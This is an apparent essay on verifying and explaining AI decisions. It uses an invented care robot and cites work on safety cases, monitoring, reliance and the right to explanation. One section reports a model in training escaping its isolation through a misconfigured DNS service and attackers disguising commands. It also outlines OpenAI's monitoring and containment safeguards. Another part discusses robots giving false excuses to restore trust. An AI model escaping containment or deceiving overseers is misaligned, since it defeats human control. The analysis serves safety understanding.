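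The server can allow an action, hold it for a person to review, or deny it. It applies the strictest verdict from the ordinary permissions, the check of the form and the separate controls on the action's effects. A convincing explanation therefore can't get an action approved if the permissions or the effect controls would stop it. If an agent reports high uncertainty, its action goes to review, but claiming to be certain gives it no advantage.

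Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, in 96 of which the proposed action or the explanation contradicted an important fact. They compared the full check with weaker versions:

| What the software requires | Contradictory proposals allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Any written reason | 60 |
| A properly completed form | 55 |
| A form that matches the command | 35 |
| A form that matches the command and the server's other facts | 0 |

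When the software accepted any written reason, it stopped the other 36 proposals only because they used high-risk tools, which always went to review.

The perfect score in the last row shows only that the software follows its rules, because Zhu and Wang took the correct answers from those same rules. It doesn't show that the rules would stop a determined attacker. They also tested the software on 12 attacks adapted from a public banking benchmark. The existing rule about high-risk tools already held all 12 for review, and the full check denied them instead. The software never carried out an action in these tests. Both researchers belong to Accentrust, an organisation that maintains related software, and they haven't released their code.

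Language models also have to fill in the form correctly. Two of the four models that Zhu and Wang tried got the expected result in all 24 first attempts, but one did so in only 7, so some legitimate actions would have to wait. Letting the models correct their forms after feedback fixed 3 results but spoiled 8 that had been right.

The server's facts can also be wrong. If the manufacturer registers "keep carers informed about refusals" as something every patient has asked for, the message to the daughter passes the check. But when the facts are right, the check works even if the explanation is unfaithful, because the check concerns what the action will do, not why the model chose it.

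### Making the case for safety

Each of these methods covers only part of the robot, and a safety case brings the parts together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the care robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for reminding people who live alone to take their medicine. The manufacturer could divide it into smaller claims:

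| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules send every risky refusal to somebody | The check of all sixteen combinations | A later change to the table |
| The robot recognises refusals | Tests on recorded conversations | An accent missing from the recordings |
| The harm predictions are good enough | A comparison with hospital records | A new medicine |
| Somebody answers the call | The duty nurses' response times | A staff shortage |

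The argument is that if all four claims hold, a dangerous refusal will rarely go unnoticed. Writing the argument out shows that the strongest evidence, the complete check, supports only one row. Even an excellent rule table won't help a patient if the robot doesn't recognise their refusal.

Safety cases can also include moral claims. Lee and colleagues mention work by Porter and colleagues in which the main claims are ethical principles such as fairness and transparency. They also accept explanations of a model's inner workings as evidence, alongside formal proofs, tests, expert judgement and records from actual use.

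They think traditional safety cases don't transfer easily to modern AI. An aircraft's control system has a precise specification and components that engineers understand, so its safety case stays largely valid until the design changes. Developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. Developers also often lack an agreed standard of correct behaviour, so they argue that the system is no worse than the one it replaces. The company that supplies the model may also update it without asking the care robot's manufacturer, which could make earlier tests of the robot obsolete.

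Dykstra suggests that organisations should record what they still don't know about a system, name the people responsible for it, and keep this record current as the system changes.

### What the specification leaves out

The main objection is that engineers can only check for what somebody thought to require. The repaired rule table meets the doctors' requirement in all sixteen combinations, yet it still sends the woman's secret to her daughter. It would also pass if the manufacturer replaced the daughter with an insurance company employee, since that employee is "some person".

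The inputs can be incomplete too. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot in a smoker's home should confirm that he knows the dangers and then let him smoke. The care robot's table has no input for whether the woman understands what could happen if she misses her tablet, so the robot could not treat an informed refusal differently from a confused one, however its rules were arranged.

Learned perception is also hard to verify. If the woman says "Maybe after lunch", the speech software has to decide whether she has refused. Nobody can define a refusal exactly in terms of sound, so engineers cannot prove that the software will recognise one. They can only measure how often it gets it right. If it misses 5 per cent of refusals, the robot does nothing on those mornings, even though the proof about the rule table is still correct. If the rules and the perception are separate modules, as Dennis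 and Fisher propose, engineers can at least verify the rules.

Flexible systems also meet situations nobody listed. Suppose the woman refuses because the pharmacy has sent her another patient's tablets. If harm doesn't seem likely, a robot that follows the table will keep reminding her to take them. A language model might understand the problem immediately, which is a good reason to use one. But that flexibility also lets it do things that no specification mentions. Training a model on the reasons behind its rules may help in such cases, though it gives no guarantee.

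Explanations can help engineers find a missing requirement. The engineers would learn from a complaint alone that the woman was unhappy with the alert. The robot's answer was that it alerts her daughter "even if you have asked me not to", so they also learn that asking for privacy could never have made a difference, and can now write a requirement about such requests.

Their first attempt might be that if the patient asks for privacy, the robot tells nobody about a refusal. This contradicts the doctors' requirement in two of the sixteen combinations, those with a risky refusal and a request for privacy, so no rule table could meet both. The engineers then look at what the woman actually said, which was that the robot shouldn't tell her daughter. They narrow the requirement to that and rewrite the table:

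| Rule | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dose refused, harm likely, daughter reachable, no request for privacy | Alert the daughter |
| 2 | Any other refusal with likely harm | Ring the duty nurse |
| 3 | Any other refusal | Remind the woman |
| 4 | Anything else | Wait |

Rule 1 now covers one combination, Rule 2 covers three, Rule 3 covers four and Rule 4 covers eight. Both requirements hold in all sixteen combinations, as long as the nurse answers. The check can't show whether the woman would mind the nurse knowing, so somebody should ask her.

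### Design, containment and monitoring together

No one can check a frontier model in every situation it might meet, so developers combine several incomplete safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. OpenAI now thinks that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training on frontier models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

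The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures:

- Design: AI agents and people look for flaws in the training tasks that would reward cheating, and the scoring penalises models that try to exploit a test. Developers also track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which training can't go ahead.
- Containment: developers attack their own isolated environments, using partly trained versions of the models those environments have to hold.
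- Monitoring: a live system looks for misconduct, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically.

OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them later. This wouldn't prevent an agent from creating a false record, as some of the Hugging Face attackers did when they disguised their commands.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require a second team member to look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissenting report. The training team must answer the report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all affected training if a new weakness might invalidate the case.

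After a serious incident, researchers should look for the root cause by removing parts of the training or rerunning it from selected points. The guidelines treat this explanation as only one part of a system that is meant to work before anyone understands what went wrong.

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to later stages, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. Once employees use the model as an assistant, it needs access to real files and services, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own good behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding system.

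An incident before the September guidelines had already shown why one safeguard isn't enough. In August, OpenAI announced tighter network restrictions for its research systems. On 20 September, a model in training got round the isolation and gained limited access to the internet through a misconfigured domain name service, which translates website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

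These measures require considerable resources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Part of the monitoring system reads the models' internal activity at every token, so it doesn't rely only on what they write. Tighter containment also took substantial engineering work and delayed research.

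Most of these safeguards don't depend on correctly explaining a model's misconduct. Their weakness is that the leaders who hold the vetoes all work for the company that wants to finish the training. The guidelines ask for auditors to have enough access to check a safety case, but don't give them a veto.

### Before use or after a failure

The care robot's rule table had two faults, and a different method found each one. Checking all sixteen combinations revealed the fault affecting patients whose daughters could not be reached, although none of those patients had complained. The check missed the breach of privacy because no requirement mentioned privacy. The woman's complaint and the robot's explanation exposed the privacy fault, but relying on them alone would have left the other fault in place for years.

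| Approach | What it does best | Main cost | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Finds any breach of a stated requirement, however rare | An exact specification and an accurate model of the system | Before use and after every change |
| A readable model | Lets experts dispute the rule itself | Effort to build, and for some tasks none exists | During design |
| Run-time limits | Stop a forbidden act whatever led to it | Reliable records, delays and people to review held actions | At the moment of action |
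| A safety case | Shows what the whole claim to safety rests on | Staff time and constant updating | Before each new stage of use |
| Explanation after a failure | Reveals requirements that nobody wrote down | Somebody has already suffered the failure, and the explanation needs testing | After the event |

How much work the manufacturer should do in advance depends largely on whether anyone can undo the failure. If the robot's reminders come too early, the manufacturer can wait for complaints, ask the robot why it spoke at seven o'clock and change the setting. It can't take back a message to the daughter, or help a patient who collapsed because nobody heard about her refusal. To prevent failures like these, the manufacturer should write the requirement and check that the robot meets it before the robot arrives, and block any message that the patient's instructions don't allow.

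## How explanations change people's trust and judgement

Under the care robot's new rules, many risky refusals end with a call to the duty nurse, who decides what to do. Even a robot that has passed every check will sometimes mispredict harm and give her bad advice. Explaining the advice can prevent harm only by influencing her decision. She has to follow the advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance.

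### Counting good and bad reliance

Suppose the nurse gets 100 recommendations a month, each of them either "visit today" or "no visit needed", and 80 are right. She either accepts the recommendation or does the opposite. These invented figures show how she might do with three versions of the robot:

| What the robot gives her | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
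|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 64 | 5 | 69 |
| Advice with an explanation that exposes mistakes | 56 | 13 | 69 |

Both explanations lead to five more right decisions, so a study that measured only accuracy would rate them equally. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends counting accepted and rejected advice separately. The persuasive explanation makes the nurse accept more right advice and more wrong advice, which helps only while the robot is mostly right. Suppose a new medicine makes the robot less reliable, so that only 40 of its 100 recommendations are right, and the nurse still accepts right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. She then makes 52 right decisions with the advice alone, 47 with the persuasive explanation and 67 with the explanation that exposes mistakes.

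The totals also count all mistakes equally. An unnecessary visit takes an hour of the nurse's time, but if she accepts a wrong "no visit needed", a patient may spend the night on the floor.

In the original month, a nurse who accepted everything would have been right 80 times, more than in any row of the table. This problem is common. In a review of 106 experiments cited by Mishra and colleagues, people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

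### What onlookers learn from a robot's plan

People need a fairly accurate idea of what a robot is doing to notice when it is going wrong. Wortham and colleagues tested whether a live display of the R5 robot's plan helps people form one. Online, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot moving around a pen with a researcher, and 23 of them also saw the display, which lit up the robot's drives as they ran. At a science centre in Bristol, 55 adults watched the real robot, 27 of them with the display switched on. Everyone then answered questions about what R5 was doing and why, and a researcher marked their answers for accuracy.

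| | Online, no display | Online, with display | In person, no display | In person, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Thought the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |

The display clearly improved accuracy in both experiments. The in-person scores included a question that the researchers had dropped from the online scores, yet the paper gives a maximum of 6 for both, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. The increase in people who thought R5 was "thinking" was barely statistically significant online and not significant in person. For understanding the objective, the increase was significant in person but not online.

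Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make people less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. They suggest viewers may not have realised how many steps it takes to drive around a pen. The display didn't make people rate R5 as more intelligent, but the online result still complicates the EPSRC principle that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, because people can understand a robot's behaviour better and also become more inclined to think it has a mind.

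Even with the display, the average score was not much more than half marks. Some viewers with science or engineering degrees had elaborate theories, such as that R5 was making a three-dimensional map and might then throw something into a bucket. Among those who watched in person with the display, 89 per cent said they understood what the robot was trying to do, so some of them were probably surer than their answers justified. Nobody had to decide whether to follow or stop R5, so the experiments measured understanding but not reliance.

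A display also doesn't help people who don't look at it. In *Here's Looking at You, Robot* (2023), people debated with a robot whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing several others (the footbridge dilemma). When a screen showed additional information, people rated the robot as more competent, but the information didn't correlate with how much they trusted it. Trust was related to how their impressions of the robot's mind and social qualities changed during the debate. When they described the robot, they focused on its gaze and speech. A screen like this could make a robot seem competent without helping people find flaws in its argument.

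### Advice that comes with reasons

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how these reasons affect readers. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help. They then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from an invented model called Theta. The answers were either right or wrong, and came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer, but didn't necessarily describe how a model had arrived at it.

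Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, as the persuasive explanation does in the nurse's table. Sources also made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and made them rely less on wrong ones. When people saw an explanation, sources or both, they were more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

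Explanations did help in one situation, when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself. People relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The contradictions also arose naturally in the models' text, so those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

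Kim and colleagues review several possible reasons why explanations often fail to protect people from a system's mistakes. Readers may not examine explanations closely, and may judge them by how fluent or expert they sound. They may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy, or they may lack the knowledge to spot the mistake. Readers could use the contradictions and the sources to catch an error without already knowing the answer, which most explanations don't allow. Mishra and colleagues similarly cite research suggesting that reliance depends on whether people can verify a claim for themselves.

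The nurse would find it hard to check the robot's claim that missing this tablet is dangerous, but could more easily check its claim that the patient also missed yesterday's tablet. The nurse may remember handing it to her, and would then know that the robot's record was wrong.

But extra detail doesn't necessarily help. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

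When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, although the advice was no more likely to be right in those cases. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Explanations in words made people's decisions more accurate, but they too worked by making people follow the advice more, not by helping them tell good advice from bad. Outside the experiment, two assessments are often more reliable when they agree, so the participants' habit was reasonable even though it didn't help them here. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

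They also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the advice didn't improve it further. This is an average, so explanations could still help in some tasks and do harm in others. But it suggests that a manufacturer shouldn't expect explanations to reduce overreliance unless it has tested them on the people who will use the system.

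Other kinds of information may work better than explanations. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), explanations in words or pictures barely changed how well people's reliance on the AI matched its correctness, but showing the AI's confidence improved the match significantly. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If a robot showed 95 per cent confidence in its mistakes, people would be more likely to rely on them.

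*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes helping people understand the system from getting them to consider the evidence themselves. The care company could do the latter by having the nurse enter her own judgement before the robot's recommendation appears. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing. They reduce overreliance but take more effort, so a nurse with fifty calls to answer may not welcome them.

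*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to correct underreliance without encouraging people who already trust the system too much. This makes sense if a nurse's distrust of a robot is mistaken. But if she doubts the robot because it was wrong yesterday, her doubt is justified, and the robot would respond by giving her more reasons to accept its advice.

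### Justifying an act that people condemn

The woman in the flat has to decide whether to confide in the robot again after it told her daughter, rather than whether to take advice. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* deals with this kind of case, in which two norms conflict and a robot upholds one by violating the other. The researchers compared explanations of the act with justifications that also named the norms and values it upheld.

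In three experiments with 3,596 people, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when people disagreed with what the robot had done. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular act and still credit it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. A robot answered questions such as why it hadn't left a shop with everything it was holding. People trusted it more to obey norms in a principled way when its answers referred to the norms it was following than when its answers were more superficial.

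A justification can restore trust without changing the robot's conduct. Suppose the care robot keeps its original rules, but its justification persuades the woman to trust it again, and next month she tells it about another missed tablet. The robot will tell her daughter about that one too, whereas the woman would have kept it secret if she had stayed suspicious.

Sometimes the restored trust is deserved. If the robot usually makes good decisions and the woman has stopped trusting it after one hard case, a justification may correct her view. It is useful if it helps her predict what the robot will do next. "I put your life above your secrets, and I would do it again" does this if it is true, so she can decide what to tell the robot in future. But an unfaithful justification can sound just as convincing, and language models' explanations are least useful for predicting what the models will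 do in moral dilemmas.

### Blaming a fault or admitting a choice

Giving reasons for a deliberate act can also reduce trust. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 students each played two military missions in a computer game. A guide, either a virtual soldier or a four-legged robot, was supposed to lead them around hidden explosives. In each mission, an explosive went off just ahead of them but hurt no one.

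The guide then gave one of two explanations. In one mission, it admitted that it had advised the student badly and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Before the explosion, the average ratings of the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity were all about 4 out of 5. The table shows the ratings just after the explosion and again after the explanation:

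| Rating, out of 5 | Guide blames an error | Guide admits a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4, then 3.0 | 2.4, then 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1, then 3.8 | 3.2, then 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0, then 3.8 | 3.1, then 3.2 |

Whether the guide was a human or a robot made no significant difference. Every student got an explanation, so part of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion, but that wouldn't account for the difference between the two explanations. The students also found the guide less likeable when it admitted a choice, but they weren't significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

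The rise in the ability ratings after the error is odd, because the students had just learned that the guide's sensor was too weak for its main job, and nobody had replaced it. Some blamed only the sensor, which they treated as separate from the guide. Students correctly learned from the admission of a choice that the guide would risk their safety to save time. Kox and colleagues point out that trust should fit the partner's real qualities, and that a fall in trust can be a sensible response.

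The results seem to conflict with the experiments on justifications. One possible reason is that the guide cited lost time, which is a weaker excuse for endangering someone than a moral norm. The students had also been in danger themselves, at least in the game, whereas people in the justification experiments were observing and judging the robot. The woman is in a similar position to the students, because the robot disclosed her secret.

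If a manufacturer chose its robot's explanations by how much trust they restored, these results would give it a reason to have the robot blame a fault. Saying "I'm sorry, I didn't register your request" might repair the woman's trust better than the true answer, which is that no request for privacy could have stopped the alert. But the false explanation would lead her to expect her next request to work.

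Such explanations don't always repair trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also describes a simulated emergency in which more people followed a robot out of the building if it had tried to repair their trust during its earlier failure than if it had tried afterwards. The timing of the message wouldn't make the robot a better guide, and following one that had already failed could be dangerous in a real fire.

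### Refusing a command

A robot may also have to give reasons for something it won't do. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied commands that were both wrong and difficult to carry out. They showed 97 people videos in which someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and chose the best of four refusals for each, which gave 291 choices in total:

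| The robot's refusal | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| "I cannot do that", with no reason | 20 |
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would probably fail | 13 |
| It would be wrong, and it would probably fail | 126 |

People wanted the moral reason, alone or with the practical one, in 89 per cent of cases, regardless of how harmful or difficult the act was. Those who wanted only the moral reason often thought the practical one was irrelevant or weakened the refusal. Others wanted both so that people would understand what the robot can and can't do, or because they thought giving both would discourage the person from asking again.

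The reason a robot gives for refusing a request affects what people expect from it. Suppose the daughter asks the care robot to fetch her mother's diary from a high shelf. If it says that it can't reach the shelf, she may take the diary down herself and ask the robot to read it aloud. If it says that the diary is private, she knows that moving it won't help. But if the robot has no rule about private papers, the moral reason is false, and her mother may trust it with other things that it would read aloud.

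Hanson and colleagues asked which refusal people preferred, not how they would behave after hearing it. They also told participants in advance what the robot could do, so information about its abilities was less useful to them than to someone meeting the robot for the first time. Participants generally thought all the requests were wrong, even those with the empty cup, so the results may not apply to commands that people disagree about.

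### Making an unfair system look fair

Explanations can calm people's suspicions whether or not the suspicions are justified. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch study overly generous offers from people and robots, such as a cookie and $2. Without a good explanation, people imagine hidden risks or bad intentions. A plausible explanation reduces these suspicions, but it may not be true. Hanson and colleagues mention research by Schoeffer suggesting that combining explanations can make a system seem fairer and more trustworthy.

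An organisation can exploit this by choosing the most respectable explanation of an unfair system, which researchers call fairwashing. Suppose the care company uses a learned model to decide which patients get a visit from a nurse. In this invented example, 100 patients refuse a tablet:

| Patients | Number | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Missed two doses, on a standard or premium plan | 30 | 30 |
| Missed two doses, on the cheapest plan | 10 | 0 |
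| Missed one dose | 60 | 0 |

The company could publish the explanation "We visit patients who have missed two doses." This rule matches the model's decision for 90 of the 100 patients, so the company can truthfully report that its explanation is 90 per cent accurate. The rule "We visit patients who have missed two doses, unless they are on the cheapest plan" matches all 100, but the company has an obvious reason not to publish it. The first rule is wrong about ten patients, all of whom missed two doses and got no visit because they were on the cheapest plan.

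Each of the ten might notice that the rule doesn't fit her case, but since she doesn't know about the other nine, she could easily take this for a mistake or a shortage of nurses. The remaining patients have no reason to doubt the explanation, and if they react as Kim and colleagues' participants did, having an explanation will make them less likely to ask further questions.

An auditor with the company's records could find the unfairness without an explanation by comparing visits across plans for patients who had missed the same number of doses. If she saw only the published rule and its accuracy, she would also need to ask which patients made up the other 10 per cent.

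## Whether machines owe people an account of their moral choices

The ten patients on the cheapest plan could have challenged the care company's decision if they had known the real reason for it. Many people would say the company also owed them that reason. Such a duty wouldn't depend on whether explanations improve anyone's conduct. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee has to tell the patient, even if she will never operate again.

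Most philosophers who write about the duty to explain decisions accept that people should get reasons for some of them. They disagree about which decisions, who has to give the reasons, and whether an AI system can give reasons worth having.

### Why someone might need the reasons

A person who wants to contest a decision has to know what to object to. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) points out that a decision can be wrong because of false data, missing information or bad reasoning. If the care company shows a patient the data it used, she can spot a false entry or a gap. But if the company drew a bad conclusion from correct data, she can't argue against that conclusion until she knows how the company reached it.

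Some philosophers think people should have this ability even if it never changes a result. As Buijsman describes their views, Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to informed self-advocacy, which includes presenting one's own interests, navigating a system of rules, and getting mistakes corrected. Seth Lazar argues that automated systems give some people power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if its holders can explain how they use it.

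Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, adds that reasons can be useful to someone who can't change the result. A man who learns that a health insurer rejected him because of an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. Taylor also notes that a true reason may not show whether the policy behind a decision is fair. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her mortgage because she had never had a long-term loan. That seems fair if banks use loan history because it shows how reliably people repay, but the same reason conceals an unfair policy if they use it only because it tends to go with being rich.

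People who use AI systems also need reasons for the systems' results, and Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks meeting this need is the main purpose behind most calls for explainable AI. A doctor or loan officer who knows why a system reached its result can accept, challenge or overrule it, and can therefore take responsibility for what happens. On this view, the explanation should go to the user. A picture showing which parts of a brain scan led to a diagnosis may help a radiologist but be of no use to the patient. Robbins accepts that the patient should sometimes get an explanation as well, for other ethical reasons, such as letting her contest a mistake.

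A third argument is that a moral agent must be able to give its reasons for acting, so that others can hold it to account. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, observe that we usually need to know people's motives before we can blame or praise them. If a human carer had told the daughter about the tablet, the woman would judge him differently depending on whether he feared for her life or wanted a tip.

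### Who would have to give them

The argument about blame is hard to apply to a machine. A human carer who gives a bad answer can lose the woman's respect or his job, and can try to make amends. The care robot can produce an apology, but it has no job or reputation of its own to lose. Taylor compares asking an automated system to account for itself to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. In Moor's terms, the robot isn't a full ethical agent, and Robbins holds that only human beings can be morally accountable.

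So if anyone owes the woman an account, it is the people who built the robot and put it in her flat. The manufacturer has to answer for the rule that overrode her privacy, the pharmacy for marking the tablet as critical, and the care company for letting a patient's plan affect who gets a visit. The robot can deliver their account, as a receptionist might, without owing one itself.

This also means a company can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain, since it chose to use that system. Taylor suggests that an automated system might have the reasons of the organisation behind it by proxy, but notes that organisations often keep these secret too. The care company could say why it included the payment plan in its data even if nobody could explain how the model used it.

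### Decisions that need no explanation

Robbins objects to principles that require AI as such to be explainable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, because nobody is hurt. It would be odd to conclude from the first case that children must explain everything they do.

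The same goes for software. A bank's fraud detector may lock a customer's card until she confirms a payment, and she doesn't need it to explain its reasoning because she makes the final decision herself. Robbins also describes a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised cardiac arrests with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and did so about 30 seconds sooner. A rule against unexplainable AI would ban this program, and more people would die.

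Robbins is right that the stakes should decide when people are owed reasons, but it is harder to tell which decisions have low stakes. He says the emergency program can't cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. The care robot's "no visit needed" has the same problem. It is harmless as long as the nurse treats it as one opinion among several and keeps thinking about the patients it clears. Whether a decision needs an explanation therefore depends partly on how people come to use the system.

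### The catch

For decisions that do need explaining, Robbins describes a catch-22. An explanation helps a loan officer only if she can tell acceptable reasons, such as "the applicant has little debt", from unacceptable ones, such as "the applicant is short". But if she already knows which reasons are acceptable, Robbins says, somebody could write them into an ordinary program, and the bank would not need machine learning.

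This works well for simple decisions. One readable rule about heart tablets and missed doses could replace the care robot's model of harm. But the argument assumes that someone who can recognise a bad reason can also write a complete set of good ones, and often they can't.

Suppose the decision to visit a patient depends on ten yes-or-no facts about her, one of which is whether she is on the cheapest plan. The nurse knows that the plan is an unacceptable reason. The other nine facts can combine in 512 ways, and a rule must assign "visit" or "no visit" to each. That leaves 2⁵¹² possible rules that ignore the plan, and most of them are absurd. The nurse can't work out which rule to write just from knowing that the plan is an unacceptable reason, but she can reject a decision that relied on it.

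Even a full list of good reasons may be impossible to program. A nurse might agree that a patient's fear should count, but nobody could write an ordinary program that recognises fear in everything a patient might say. That would take a learned system, and the nurse might still want to know what in the patient's words led it to detect fear.

Robbins does see a use for explanations that surprise people. If a medical system gave a patient's eye colour as a reason for a diagnosis, researchers could test whether eye colour indicates the disease. If it does, he thinks they should put that fact into an ordinary program. He therefore sees the explanation as contributing to science and not to the ethics of the decision.

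### Whether an explanation made afterwards has any moral value

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations, such as those from LIME and SHAP, have no ethical value. He divides the outputs of AI systems according to whether anyone can check them. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right, so the doctor has all the control she needs without an explanation. If a program recommends someone as the best candidate for a job, no test can show whether it is right, because even if that candidate does well, somebody else might have done better.

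In the second kind of case, Robbins says, people have to judge the considerations themselves. A hiring committee, for example, argues about whether a long list of publications should count, and defends its answer. A post-hoc explanation can't replace that argument. He compares such an explanation to a guess about a committee's reasons by outsiders who know only who applied and who got the job. He also argues that people can't check the explanation, because the system's real patterns don't correspond to human concepts. Someone who knows no German has the same problem when given an English translation of a German sentence.

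In a related complaint, Babic and Cohen call the promise of explainable AI a bait and switch. The public asks for the actual reasons for a decision and gets an explanation that software put together later. They fault such explanations for being not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. As a result, people can't safely plan by them, learn the true reasons from them, or use them to assign blame.

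A decision can have more than one true explanation, and it matters which one a person hears. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income plus twice her savings is at least £100,000. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £20,000 has a total of £80,000, so she is refused. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with £20,000 more income, or with £10,000 more in savings. If she hears only the first explanation, she may give up, although she could have saved the £10,000 in two years. This bank knows its own rule, but when software has to approximate a model that people can't read, its explanation may be wrong as well as incomplete.

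These are good reasons to distrust post-hoc explanations, but Robbins's conclusion is too strong. A biopsy checks only the moles that the program classifies as cancerous. If the program classifies a dangerous mole as harmless, the patient may go home without a biopsy. Similarly, nobody visits the patients whom the care company's model rejects, so nobody finds out that day which of them needed help.

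A person can also test a translation without knowing the language. If someone says that the German word on a door means "push", pushing the door is a fair check. Likewise, if an explanation names a patient's plan as the reason for a decision, the company can change only the plan in the data. If the decision changes, the company has learned something of obvious moral importance.

Such tests are much better at exposing a bad reason than at ruling one out. Robbins points out that a model can use a combination of innocent-looking facts as a substitute for race, and that people may never recognise the combination. An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore weak evidence that race played no part. Companies are more likely to offer explanations to reassure people that no bad reason was involved, and Robbins's scepticism about that use seems justified.

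### Accuracy and the people who use it

Other critics of a duty to explain are concerned about accuracy. Alex London argues that medicine has always used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. If doctors insist on an explainable system and it is less accurate, some patients will get worse diagnoses. Defenders of the duty shouldn't dismiss this objection, since a patient would usually accept an unexplained decision if it made the right treatment more likely.

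Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with help from an AI system that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applicants. Those with an 85 per cent accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

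These studies show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that standard explanations rarely do, though he cites a few experiments in which explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance. He also argues that a company that knows why its system made a mistake can correct it, so that decisions improve over time.

His practical proposal is to give AI a role in which a person can still explain the final decision without mentioning the AI. He gives three examples:

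- A system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results, which she understands.
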